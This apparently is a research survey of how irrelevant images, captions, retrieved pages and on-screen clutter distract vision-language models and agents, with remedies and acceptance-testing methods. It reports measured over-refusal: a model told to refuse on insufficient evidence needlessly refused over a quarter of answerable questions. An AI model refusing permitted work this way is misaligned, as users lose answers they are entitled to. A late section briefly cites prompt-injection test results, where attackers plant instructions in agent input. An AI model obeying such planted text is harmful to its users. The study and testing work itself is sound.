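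The location of the irrelevant change also seems to matter. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) tested different backgrounds with only one object on the table, which rules out confusion between objects. Changing the tabletop affected the robot more than changing something farther away. With a tablecloth already on the table, adding a backdrop with dinosaurs made no noticeable difference. However, with 50 attempts per model and background, the margin of error is up to about 14 percentage points, so the backdrop could still have had a modest effect.

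In *CLAP* (2026), average success rates varied widely among three models tested with a patterned tablecloth, altered lighting and new objects: 70.0% for CLAP-RF, 56.7% for π0.5 and 16.7% for UniVLA. The paper suggests that UniVLA does badly because it is trained to reconstruct images, which makes it encode visual details irrelevant to the action. But the new objects sometimes replaced the target instead of serving as distractors, so these averages also reflect how well each model handles an unfamiliar target.

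### Surgical images and clinical text

In medicine, a VLM usually advises a clinician, who decides what to do, so the main risk is a wrong answer that nobody corrects. The clearest measure of the effect of irrelevant text is MoGround's average flip rate of 10.5% on radiology images.

Tests of surgical images have mostly examined a different weakness. *SurgCheck* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked five VLMs two versions of each question about frames from operations. The original version names the instruments or tissues in the frame, while the second replaces those names with a box, an arrow, a position or a description that identifies the same thing. The frame and the right answer stay the same, but all five models did worse on the second version.

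The names are part of the question and help the model, so they are not distractors. But they may help too much. If a question asks what the scissors are doing, for instance, a model can make a good guess, "cutting", without using the image.

A model that answers questions about surgical images by guessing from the question's wording will look robust to irrelevant objects or annotations in the frame, as will one that guesses at random. A useful test of distraction therefore needs questions that the model can't answer without the image.

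*SUREON* (Perez, Rau and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from narrated surgical videos and removes questions that other models could guess without seeing the video. No model scored above 53%, and expert surgeons scored 64.9%. These scores measure surgical reasoning in general, so they don't show how much irrelevant content contributes to the models' errors. The surgeons' score suggests that a clinician reviewing a model's answers would miss some of the wrong ones, at least on questions this hard.

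In a clinic, a doctor might upload a patient's new scan with an old report describing a healed fracture in another bone, then ask whether the new scan shows a fracture. Distracted by the report, the model wrongly answers yes. The doctor could catch the error by spending a few minutes rechecking the scan, but otherwise the patient may get an unnecessary treatment or scan. This example is invented, but each part resembles something in the controlled tests, where on-topic text did more harm than unrelated text.

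### How irrelevant documents push out the evidence

Companies often connect a VLM to a search system, called a retriever, because their documents are too long to fit into one input. The retriever ranks documents or pages by how well they match the question and passes the top few to the VLM. Irrelevant material can outrank the evidence and keep it from reaching the VLM, or it can arrive with the evidence and mislead the model.

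In *Chaos in the Text*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant images or text passages from Wikipedia to collections of charts and slides stored as images. Adding images lowered the quality of the search ranking only modestly, while adding the same number of text passages lowered it sharply.

This happens because retrievers score text higher than images, even when the two have the same content. When the relevant document was an image, each of the three retrievers tested this way scored a closely matching but irrelevant text above it for most questions.

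Ordinary training does nothing to correct this. A retriever learns by increasing the relevant document's share of a softmax over all candidates. Let *s*⁺ be the relevant document's score, *s*<sub>d</sub> the score of each candidate and *τ* a scaling constant. If every text document gets the same bonus *c* and all the candidates are text, the bonus cancels:

$$\frac{e^{(s^+ + c)/\tau}}{\sum_d e^{(s_d + c)/\tau}} = \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{\sum_d e^{s_d/\tau}}$$

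The retriever therefore ranks text well against text, and images well against images, whatever the size of the bonus. In a mixed collection, the bonus no longer cancels out. Suppose the chart that answers a question scores 0.40 and an irrelevant paragraph would score 0.25 without the bonus. A bonus of 0.20 raises the paragraph's score to 0.45, which puts it above the chart.

Two older retrievers, CLIP-ViT-L/14 and SigLIP2, averaged 48.1 and 40.9 on six collections of images, on a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking. When the researchers merged the collections and mixed text with images, the averages fell to 9.2 and 3.8. Merging also gave the retrievers more documents to search, which accounts for an unknown part of the decline.

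These scores describe only rankings. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) tested how a missing page affects answers by giving Qwen3-VL-8B questions that need several pages of a long document. The model answered 39.2% of questions correctly with all the required pages, 18.5% without the required page that the retriever ranked lowest, and 15.9% without the one ranked highest.

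If someone asks for last quarter's sales and the number appears only in a chart, a few irrelevant paragraphs may push that chart out of the search results. The VLM then can't read the number, and it may give one from the paragraphs instead of reporting that the number is missing. A user who sees only the answer can't tell that the search went wrong.

### When the right page arrives with others

The same study also gave the models every required page, then added up to 18 others from the same document, starting with those the retriever ranked highest. Accuracy fell from 54.4% to 43.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 46.1% to 31.4% for Google's Gemma 3 12B. Both models lost the most accuracy with the first three added pages.

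Each addition corrected some answers and made others wrong. The accuracies alone imply that the 18 pages made at least 21% of Qwen's right answers wrong, and at least 32% of Gemma's. Some corrections may have come from useful information on the added pages, since the people who labelled the required pages could have missed some of them.

The extra pages also made the input much longer, since 18 pages at 456 image tokens each add more than 8,000 tokens, not counting their extracted text. The loss could come partly from this length, as with the black images in Huynh and colleagues' experiments. *MUDDLE* (2026) is designed to compare different kinds of distractor in documents of equal length, which would help separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

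People who set up such a system have to weigh the risk of missing evidence against the distractors that extra pages add. For Qwen3-VL-8B, losing one required page lowered its score by 21 to 23 points, while adding 18 extra pages lowered it by 11. Retrieving a few too many pages therefore seems less harmful than retrieving too few, although the 21-to-23-point drop covers only questions that need several pages.

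When a model has the right page but answers wrongly, distraction isn't always the cause. In *Found but Not Read*, Xia, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that even when the retriever had delivered nearly every page with evidence, adding the extracted text of those pages raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points. The models had trouble reading the evidence from the page images. Adding unrelated text in the same form had no detectable effect, which is a counterexample to the idea that any irrelevant text does harm.

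Giving the models a crop of the evidence recovered most of the gain, but drawing a box around it on the full page recovered none. This fits the experiments with several photographs, where Huynh and colleagues found that telling a model which image matters helps far less than removing the others.

Retrieved text can also do harm when it is relevant. *When RAG Hurts* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that text containing the answer can still reduce the attention a model pays to the whole image. *The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) reports that models abandoned between 34.8% and 71.4% of their correct answers when a false retrieved document contradicted the image. Neither result measures distraction by irrelevant content, but a company that counts only wrong answers could not tell the three problems apart.

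### Refusing when the answer is there

A common way to stop a model from making up answers is to tell it to say when the evidence is insufficient. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* tested this instruction on answerable and unanswerable questions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Instruction | Needless refusals | Justified refusals | Accuracy on answerable questions |
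|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 45.5% | 52.5% |
| Refuse if the evidence is insufficient | 27.7% | 74.6% | 41.4% |
| Reason first, then answer or refuse | 19.9% | 85.5% | 53.0% |

For the unanswerable questions, the model received three pages that the retriever had selected. Without any instruction to refuse, it answered 54.5% of these questions, and those answers were wrong, based on irrelevant pages or on nothing at all.

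The instruction cut such answers by more than half, but it also made the model refuse more than a quarter of the questions it had the evidence to answer. Reasoning before answering helped Qwen a good deal but helped Gemma 3 12B much less, and Gemma still refused 32.5% of answerable questions.

These needless refusals are a side effect of trying to prevent another error. Distractors didn't cause them, because the answerable questions came with only their required pages. In a real system, answerable and unanswerable questions arrive mixed together, and a user who gets a refusal can't tell whether the answer is missing from the documents or the model overlooked it.

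### Tracing a real incident to distraction

The failure rates above come from benchmarks and experiments, not from products in everyday use. Gan and colleagues based their list of problems on agents working on real phones, so pop-ups and interruptions occur outside simulations, but they measured success rates on a simulated phone. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues studied everyday use but did not record which wrong answers were due to clutter. None of these studies shows that a distractor led to harm for a real user.

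Doing so would take more than finding an advertisement on the screen when something went wrong. The agent might have failed without it. If *F*<sub>c</sub> is the failure rate on clean inputs and *F*<sub>d</sub> the rate on the same tasks with irrelevant content, then the share of failures that the irrelevant content caused is at least

$$\frac{F_d - F_c}{F_d}$$

The true share is higher if the content also causes some tasks to succeed that would otherwise have failed. The table applies this to results from three of the studies.

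| Test | Failures, clean | Failures, with additions | Share caused by the additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use, unsafe runs | 1.4% | 21.4% | At least 93% |
| Self-Operating Computer, tasks not completed | 14.4% | 28.6% | At least 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, phone tasks not completed | 25.8% | 35.2% | At least 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, document questions not answered correctly | 45.6% | 56.8% | At least 20% |
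| WebVoyager, tasks not completed | 68.7% | 82.1% | At least 16% |

In the first row, an investigator who found noise on the screen during an unsafe run could be fairly confident that it was the cause. In the last row, the agent fails so often anyway that the noise may have had nothing to do with it. (In the rows from RealGUINoise, the additions include fonts and delays as well as distractors.)

The best way to test whether irrelevant content caused a particular failure would be to remove that content and replay the same task several times, since an agent's behavior varies between runs. This requires a record of what was on the screen at each step, because advertisements and notifications change between visits and reopening the page later may not bring back the one the agent clicked.

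## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

A developer can reword the prompt, remove material from the input, change how the model computes its answer, or train the model further. Rewording the prompt takes the least effort but is the least reliable. The largest gains have come from deleting irrelevant images and from training on examples that contain distracting content. Deletion makes answers worse when it removes evidence the model needs, and training requires examples in which someone has already identified the irrelevant content.

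### Telling the model to ignore things

Liu and colleagues supplemented their science questions with an explicit instruction to ignore irrelevant information. The table shows the four results they highlight, as percentages.

| Model and distractor | Clean | Distracted | Distracted, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, added image | 63.30 | 63.30 | 73.80 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, inserted hint | 72.45 | 64.20 | 70.35 |
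| Qwen2-VL-7B, added image | 83.10 | 83.10 | 81.35 |
| CogVLM2-19B, inserted image | 89.35 | 87.47 | 85.18 |

The biggest gain, in the first row, must come from something other than protection against distraction, because the added image had not lowered the model's score and the instruction raised it 10.5 points above the clean score. The instruction may have changed how often the model answered in the expected format, for example. The gain in the second row could have the same cause. Testing the instruction on clean questions would have settled this, but Liu and colleagues report no such test.

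Zhou and colleagues measured flip rates, which are harder to misread. Their instruction warned that the caption might be irrelevant and told the model to trust the image if the two disagreed. Even with this guidance, the models did no better. Across seven open models, the average flip rate rose from 7.6% to 8.3% on the main set, from 27.4% to 29.9% on captions a person wrote to mislead, and from 2.6% to 2.9% on retrieved captions.

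Asking the same models to reason step by step was worse. Flip rates rose to 12.0%, 31.8% and 4.7%, each answer needed up to 256 extra tokens, and accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 1.5 points. On the retrieved captions, LLaVA-OneVision's flips rose from 5 to 37. Some of the new errors may be reasoning mistakes unrelated to the caption.

*Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* got slightly better results by instructing four reasoning models to identify the main object first and reason only from that object's visual attributes. Accuracy on photographs with added objects rose by 0.5 to 1.2 points. On Waterbirds, with its misleading backgrounds, a version adapted to that task raised accuracy by 1.8 to 4.0 points. Distractors also accounted for a smaller share of the attributes in the reasoning traces.

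Bae and colleagues present this as a sanity check and call the gains somewhat limited. The instruction adds only a sentence to the prompt, but whoever writes it must know that the question is about the main object. If a user asks about a price tag in the corner of a photograph, it directs the model to the wrong thing.

### Removing the irrelevant material

When Qwen2.5-VL-7B is given six images, deleting the five it doesn't choose as relevant helps far more than naming the relevant one. Huynh and colleagues report that circular accuracy, a strict measure, rises from 51.4% with all six images to 66.9% after deletion, compared with 70.7% when the model is given only the relevant image. Deletion requires a second run of the model, but that run is short because only one image remains.

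Deletion pays only if the model usually keeps the right image. Let *s* be the share of questions on which it does. Suppose it answers at its clean accuracy *A*<sub>clean</sub> when it keeps the right image and guesses among four options when it doesn't. Deletion then beats leaving everything in place if

$$s > \frac{A_{\text{distracted}} - 25\%}{A_{\text{clean}} - 25\%}$$

The table applies this to ordinary accuracy with five distractors.

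| Model | Right image kept | Needed to break even | Observed effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 76% | Large gain |
| InternVL3-8B | 67.2% | 75% | No consistent gain |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 30.2% | 74% | Clear loss |

The rule is rough, since a model may still guess better than chance from a wrong image, but it fits all three models. Under this rule, deletion suits weak models more than strong ones. If distractors lower a model's accuracy only from 95% to 94%, the selection step has to keep the evidence 98.6% of the time to match that 94%.

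Cropping and retrieval also remove irrelevant content, cropping from a picture and retrieval from a document collection. Both need the user's question to decide what to discard, and both can discard evidence needed for the answer. Qwen3-VL-8B did worse with a needed page missing than with 18 unneeded pages added, so a filter should keep material that might be relevant unless the model is very easily distracted.

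Selecting a single image also fails when the question requires more than one. If a doctor asks whether a shadow has grown since the last scan, a system that keeps only the best match discards one of the two scans needed for the comparison.

### Changing how the model computes its answer

Some methods leave the input unchanged and restrict how the model processes it. Das and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision with an attention mask that, in chosen layers, stops each image's tokens from attending to the tokens of other images. Text tokens can still attend to all the images. The method requires only the start and end positions of each image in the input.

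In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which has 24 layers, masking only the last 12 worked best. On questions about which object appears in only a minority of the images, the model scored 50.9% with that mask, compared with 28.8% when the mask covered the first 12 layers and 20.9% when it covered all 24. Early layers apparently need to exchange information between images.

Das and colleagues also trained on about 198,000 synthetic questions about several images, which makes it hard to tell what the mask contributed. The small model averaged 26.4% on their benchmark before training, 45.5% after training without the mask and 49.4% with it. On six other benchmarks, the version trained without the mask scored higher, at 42.7% compared with 41.2%. The two versions also differ in how many weights the training could change. The 7-billion-parameter model's average on their benchmark rose from 54.0%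 to 63.8%, but there is no version trained without the mask to compare it with.

By the paper's estimate, the mask cuts the small model's computation by 81%. But the mask applies to only half of the layers, so it can't cut the model's total computation by more than half. The estimate presumably covers only the attention in those layers.

Huynh and colleagues applied the same kind of mask to the last 14 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 28 layers and compared it with ordinary training on the same data. With five distractors, circular accuracy was 63.0% with the mask and 64.1% without. This agrees with their knockout experiments, since the mask doesn't block the route from the distractors to the text.

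Another remedy, delimiter token scaling, needs no training. It multiplies the internal representations of the markers between images by eight in the first four layers, to make the boundaries between images stand out. Circular accuracy with five distractors rose from 51.4% to 55.7%, with no change on clean input. The effect varied widely by question type, raising accuracy by 14.2 points on CLEVR's size questions and 10.5 on What'sUp's location questions but lowering it by 5.2 on MIMIC's counting questions. The method can't help with clutter inside a single picture, because there are no markers to strengthen.

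Contrastive decoding works on the answer scores instead. The system runs the model once with the image and the text, and once with the text alone. The difference between the two sets of scores is what the image contributed, and the method adds some of it again:

$$\ell^{*} = \ell_{\text{both}} + \mu\,(\ell_{\text{both}} - \ell_{\text{text}})$$

Suppose a model given both the image and the text scores the right option 2.0 and a wrong one 2.3. Given the text alone, it scores them 0.5 and 2.0. The image therefore added 1.5 to the right option's score and only 0.3 to the wrong one's. With *μ* at 0.5, the scores become 2.75 and 2.45, so the model picks the right option.

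Zhou and colleagues applied the correction only when the model was unsure. This lowered flip rates by 27% on the main set and 19% on the deliberately misleading captions, but did not lower them on the retrieved captions. The correction doubles the number of model runs and assumes that the answer is in the image.

One of their experiments shows how much depends on that assumption. They ran two models with the image alone, saved the internal state from which each produces its answer, and swapped that state into the run that also included the caption. When they did this only for questions whose answers they knew the caption had flipped, the swap removed 75% to 100% of the flips. When they did it for every question, accuracy on questions about the text fell by 27 to 70 points. When a trained detector chose the questions, the swap removed only 2% to 22% of the flips, so the hard part is identifying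 which answers need repair.

Giving LLaVA-7B a vision encoder trained to withstand tiny malicious changes to pixels didn't help either. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the model gained 0.85 points with added images and did slightly worse in the other three conditions.

### Training on distracted examples

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on part of their benchmark and tested them on the rest. On questions with an added image, LLaVA-7B's score rose from 51.50% to 64.64% and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 81.37% to 86.50%. They conclude that such training teaches models to ignore distractions, but they report no version trained on clean questions, so the models may just have become better at school science. This seems likely for Qwen2-VL-7B, since the added images hadn't lowered its score in the main experiment.

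Huynh and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment. They took 12,708 multiple-choice questions, none from their five test benchmarks, and made five versions of each, with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 irrelevant images. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights fixed. One version of the model learned only to give the right answers. Another also had to keep its answers consistent, by minimising

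$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{4}\sum_{N \in \{1,2,4,8\}} \mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_N)$$

- The first term, cross-entropy, is the ordinary training loss. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer.
- *p*<sub>0</sub> is the model's own distribution over the answer options when it has only the relevant image, and *p*<sub>N</sub> is its distribution with *N* distractors.
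- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *p*<sub>N</sub> has moved from *p*<sub>0</sub>. It is the sum over the options of *p*<sub>0</sub> ln(*p*<sub>0</sub>/*p*<sub>N</sub>), and it is zero if the two are identical.
- *λ* sets the weight of this penalty, which the formula averages over the four distractor counts.

The training treats *p*<sub>0</sub> as a fixed target. Otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by making its clean answers worse. Here is an invented question whose right answer is A:

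| Input | A | B | C | D | Cross-entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant image only | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.16 | – |
| Distractors barely matter | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Distractors spread doubt | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Distractors favour B | 40% | 50% | 5% | 5% | 0.92 | 0.53 |

Cross-entropy is the same in the last two rows because it depends only on the probability of A. The KL term is larger in the last row, where the distractors push the model towards a particular wrong answer. The KL term doesn't need a label for the right answer, but if the model's answer on the clean input is wrong, it trains the model towards that error, while cross-entropy trains it towards the right answer.

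The next table compares the remedies that Huynh and colleagues tested on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by circular accuracy.

| Remedy | No distractors | Five distractors | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 51.4% | 19.3 |
| Delimiter token scaling | 70.7% | 55.7% | 15.0 |
| Training with the mask between images | 72.8% | 63.0% | 9.8 |
| Ordinary training on distracted examples | 72.0% | 64.1% | 7.9 |
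| The same with the consistency term | 74.8% | 67.0% | 7.8 |
| Choosing an image and deleting the rest | 70.7% | 66.9% | 3.8 |

The full method raises accuracy by 15.6 points with five distractors, and ordinary training on the same examples accounts for 12.7 of those points. The consistency term adds the other 2.9, but it also adds 2.8 on clean input, so the drop in accuracy caused by distractors hardly changes. The term seems to make the model more accurate overall rather than harder to distract. The 2.9-point gain is the best result from four values of *λ*. With the smallest value, accuracy was 63.8%, slightly below ordinary training.

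The attention measurements fit this interpretation. After training, with or without the consistency term, the question's tokens attended less to the distractors and more to the relevant image.

The consistency term did reduce the loss of clean accuracy caused by ordinary training. On MIMIC's counting questions, ordinary training lowered clean accuracy from 68.0% to 61.2%, while training with the term kept it at 67.9%. On What'sUp, clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 85.9% with ordinary training and to 88.4% with the term. Huynh and colleagues say their method preserves single-image performance, which is true on average but not on every benchmark.

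With five distractors, deletion scored 66.9% without any training, nearly the same as the trained model's 67.0%. But the trained model answers in one run and can't discard the evidence. It also doesn't need anyone to identify the relevant image, although the people who built its training data had to know which one it was.

### A robustness setting that developers can adjust

Zhou and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for seven open models on only 2,050 questions. For questions about the image, they removed the caption half of the time, used the true caption a quarter of the time, and used a false caption that pointed to a wrong option the remaining quarter. For questions about the text, they kept both inputs and penalised the model for departing from its original answers.

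The result is a change to the model's weights, which they call a robustness vector. They add only part of it:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + w\,\Delta$$

The factor *w* scales the vector that is merged into the model. At 0, the model is unchanged, and at 1 it gets the full effect of the training. Zhou and colleagues chose 0.5. At 1.5, one model lost 10.3 points on general benchmarks. Once merged, the vector adds no computation and requires no information about the user's question.

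| Test captions | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Average reduction | Change in overall accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | 7.6% | 3.7% | 51% | +4.4 |
| Written to mislead | 27.4% | 13.6% | 47% | +4.7 |
| Retrieved | 2.6% | 1.9% | 29% | +0.6 |

General accuracy fell by 0.1 points on average and by 1.2 points in the worst case, Qwen2-VL-2B. The flip rate fell for every model on every set, but sometimes only slightly, as with the 4% reduction for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the misleading captions.

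Reducing flips didn't always improve accuracy. On the retrieved set, four of the seven models lost a little overall accuracy, and the average gain of 0.6 points came almost entirely from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the weakest model. When models had to write their answers instead of choosing from four options, the reductions in flip rate shrank to 39%, 24% and 11%.

### Do the gains carry over to unfamiliar distractors?

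A model could learn to ignore only the particular clutter in its training data. Cai and colleagues tested this most directly. They trained models on picture questions with unrelated facts or false descriptions added, and on written questions with unrelated photographs or blank images added. They then tested the models with stray text from scanned forms and screenshots of phone apps, which had not appeared in training.

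Besides the extra data, their full method uses adversarial training and a consistency term much like that of Huynh and colleagues. In the adversarial training, each step finds the small changes to the irrelevant tokens' vectors that would most increase the model's error, makes those changes, and trains the model to answer correctly anyway.

The hardest test combines unfamiliar distractors with datasets not used in training. The table shows accuracy drops in points, so a negative number is a gain.

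| Model | Food-101 with stray text: untrained | Extra data only | Full method | ARC with screenshots: untrained | Extra data only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.6 | 7.8 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 19.9 | −1.0 | 7.5 | −2.8 | −3.4 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

For LLaVA, training on distracted examples alone didn't transfer at all, but the full method removed more than half of the accuracy drop caused by distractions on Food-101 and most of it on ARC. With those examples alone, InstructBLIP looks robust only because the training lowered its clean accuracy on Food-101 from 67.9% to 55.5%. With the full method, its clean accuracy was 95.6%. The added loss terms therefore matter more here than in Huynh and colleagues' experiment, probably because this test requires more transfer.

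The method takes more compute than training a LoRA adapter, since it trains the entire language model and computes the adversarial changes at every step. It didn't harm general ability, at least on three benchmarks of questions about images. LLaVA-1.5-7B's overall score rose from 63.8% to 66.8%, compared with 64.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on such questions.

Huynh and colleagues trained their model on data rich in science diagrams, medical images and geometry, and the gains carried over to new subjects in tests about shapes and locations. But the distractors in both the training data and the tests were whole extra images, so it is unknown whether the model would also resist a misleading caption or a pop-up. Zhou and colleagues didn't test their vector in agents or retrieval systems.

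### Do models learn to ignore what they need?

Training a model to disregard text is risky because another user's question may depend on that text. Zhou and colleagues checked for this on two models with the retrieved set. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the robustness vector lowered the flip rate from added text by about 0.6 points and raised the flip rate from added images by 0.3 points. For LLaVA-NeXT-8B, it lowered the text flip rate by about 0.9 points and raised the image flip rate by 2.4 points, from a base of 3.0%. A developer whose users ask about documents as often as photographs would be worse off using the vector on LLaVA-NeXT-8B.

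Narrow training can do far more damage. Cai and colleagues compared their method with a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned only to classify pictures. That version scored 35.8% on MMBench, compared with 64.3% for the original model. Cai and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both mixed ordinary questions and questions that depend on text into their training, which seems to prevent the worst of the damage.

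Training on false descriptions could teach a model to disregard text it should use. After Cai and colleagues' training, LLaVA-1.5-7B classified 99.0% of the Caltech-101 pictures correctly despite a false description, up from 57.4%. Disregarding the text is right when the picture settles the question, but the model might also disregard a user's correction or a label that explains an ambiguous scan.

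Such harm is most likely on questions that need several sources at once. Das and colleagues tested questions that need several images. Their masked 7-billion-parameter model improved at counting objects across images, from 29.7% to 51.2%, but got slightly worse at listing them, from 56.6% to 55.0%. However, each of Huynh and colleagues' training questions had exactly one relevant image, and every MoGround question has its answer in exactly one source. A model that had learned to pick one source and ignore the rest would do well on both.

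## How should a system be tested before anyone relies on it?

A developer can turn the research methods into an acceptance test that a product must pass before release. The test should cover the whole product, including its prompt, refusal rules and any retrieval or cropping step, because each of these can add distractors or remove evidence. The developer should test the product again after changing any of them.

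### Pairs of inputs

Each test question needs a clean input and a version with a distractor, with the same wording and settings for both. The developer counts how often the distractor turns a right answer wrong and how often it turns a wrong answer right.

Researchers often compare the two counts with McNemar's test, a significance test for paired results. With *b* broken and *r* repaired answers, it computes

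$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-r)^2}{b+r}$$

McNemar's test is useful for checking whether distractors lowered accuracy. If they broke and repaired answers equally often, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. In Zhou and colleagues' main set, captions broke 96 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers and repaired 39, which gives 24.1. They broke 128 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers and repaired 107, which gives only 1.9. That is no clear effect on accuracy, even though the flip rate was 13.6%. The decision to accept a system should therefore rest on the flip rate.

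Some answers change between runs even without a distractor, because many products generate text partly at random. Testers can measure how often this happens by running each clean input twice.

The developer also has to decide in advance how to count unreadable answers. When Zhou and colleagues told LLaVA-NeXT-8B to reason step by step, it gave no readable answer to 8.6% of general benchmark questions, and they excluded those questions from its score. A user would still get those unreadable answers, so an acceptance test should count them as failures.

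### Checking the distractors

A distractor can hide a weakness if it contains the answer, or cause an error that isn't due to distraction if it contradicts the evidence. Huynh and colleagues screened most of their candidate images with a VLM. They gave it one image at a time, and it checked whether the image contained any object in the question or could support an answer. If any image in a set failed, they discarded the whole set and drew another, up to 15 times.

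People need to review both what an automatic check like this keeps and what it rejects. In the audit of Zhou and colleagues' retrieved distractors, the two checkers reviewed the 50 rejected items. They also independently reviewed 200 that the judge model had kept, without seeing how any tested model had answered. The table leaves out items with ambiguous options.

| | Checker 1 | Checker 2 |
|---|---|---|
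| Rejected items reviewed | 50 | 46 |
| Leaked the right answer | 18 (36%) | 10 (22%) |
| Contradicted the answer or pointed outside the options | 7 (14%) | 21 (46%) |
| Kept items reviewed | 190 | 193 |
| Leaked the right answer | 1 | 0 |
| Contradicted the answer | 2 | 4 |

The checkers disagreed about many rejected items, but both found that leaks were concentrated among them. Contradictions are a bigger concern. They make up 1% to 2% of the kept items, but they could account for a noticeable part of the flip rate, which averages only 2.6% on this set.

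One remedy is to recalculate the flip rate using only items that a person has approved. Zhou and colleagues did this for their main set, where the checkers had objected to about 7% of the items they sampled. On 112 approved picture questions, the flip rate rose for three models and fell for four, by at most 1.7 points, so faulty items don't explain the flips.

*Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of damaged text, images and audio, used a stricter check. Its checkers committed to an answer based on the altered input before they saw the official one. Each checker saw only one version of an item, so nobody could rely on memory of the clean version. The same procedure would probably have caught the Distract-Bench item in which an added note changed whether the function was even.

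Strict checking can also make a test too easy. Kang and colleagues' checkers rejected 82.7% of the images with the heaviest occlusion, mostly because nobody could work out the answer. The remaining images were easier than average, which is probably why some models appeared to improve when the researchers damaged their input. A developer should therefore report how many distractors of each kind the check removed.

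### Controls

Each part of the test rules out a different explanation for a changed answer:

| Part of the test | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| The same question with and without the distractor | One set of questions was harder |
| The clean input run twice | The answer varies by chance |
| People checking the distractors | The distractor answers or contradicts the question |
| Filler text or a blank image of equal length | The input became longer |
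| Every rotation of the answer options | The model favours one option's position |
| The relevant image in different places | The evidence moved within the input |

Zhou and colleagues made filler captions by repeating one vague sentence until it had as many words as the real caption. The filler turned 3.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's right answers wrong, compared with 5.4% for the real captions. For images, solid black pictures can serve as filler, and in Huynh and colleagues' tests they accounted for about a quarter of the loss.

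The decision to accept the system should still use the full 5.4%, because a user gets a wrong answer whichever part of the caption caused it. The control helps testers choose a fix. If filler causes most of the errors, shortening the input may help more than training the model to ignore misleading content.

Option rotation applies only to multiple-choice questions. Testing a product that gives free-form answers requires reference answers and a grader, and the grader shouldn't know which answers came from inputs with distracting content.

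### Natural distractors

Artificial distractors are easy to control but may not resemble what users send. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the edits in Distract-Bench may not cover the variety of real distractions, and they recommend collecting natural ones. Huynh and colleagues sampled their distractors at random and did not determine which properties do the most harm. Real users' extra images are rarely random. For example, someone who photographs one medicine packet may well have a similar packet beside it.

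The choice of distractor may change the result about tenfold. Zhou and colleagues found an average flip rate of 2.6% with retrieved captions and 27.4% with deliberately misleading ones, although the questions also differed.

A developer whose product already has users could build a more realistic test from its logs:

1. Draw a random sample of past inputs, with users' permission and with private details removed, and take at most one input from each user. A sample of complaints would exaggerate the problem.
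2. Have two people work out the right answer to each question and mark which parts of the input it depends on. This also gives the share of inputs that contain distractors, a number missing from published research.
3. Use the original as the distracted input. Make the clean one by covering the irrelevant parts with plain grey. Cropping would also enlarge the evidence, so the developer couldn't tell whether less clutter or a bigger target had helped.
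4. Run both versions and count the broken and repaired answers.

Grey patches look unnatural and could cause errors of their own. Covering blank areas in some uncluttered pictures would show whether they do. A random sample may also miss rare but dangerous cases, such as two packets of the same drug in different strengths. These cases belong in a separate test set with its own score, since mixing them in would distort the estimate for ordinary use.

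### Published tests and system cards

Published studies include most of these parts, but not all of them together. Zhou and colleagues count flips in both directions, use filler and have people audit the distractors, but they don't report rotating the answer options. Huynh and colleagues rotate the options and control for length, but a model does most of the checking. Neither study takes its evidence-distractor pairs from real users' inputs. For agents, RealGUINoise compares clean and noisy versions of the same task and counts unsafe actions separately.

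AI companies publish system cards, which report how a new model was tested, but the results may concern a problem other than irrelevant content. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 describes agent tests for malicious use, influence operations and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the input. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

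These figures don't show how well a model handles ordinary clutter, since a model that ignores a hidden command could still copy a price from the wrong row of a table. It is unclear whether any company's 2026 system card reports results for ordinary clutter. A buyer who needs them should ask the company or run the test.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a system answers 300 unrelated questions correctly on clean input, and gets all 300 right again with distractors. Its true flip rate needn't be zero. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no flips in *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

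$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 trials, the bound is 0.99%. A system with a higher flip rate would pass this test less than 5% of the time. Only questions that the system answers correctly on clean input count as trials, so at 95% clean accuracy the developer needs about 316 questions.

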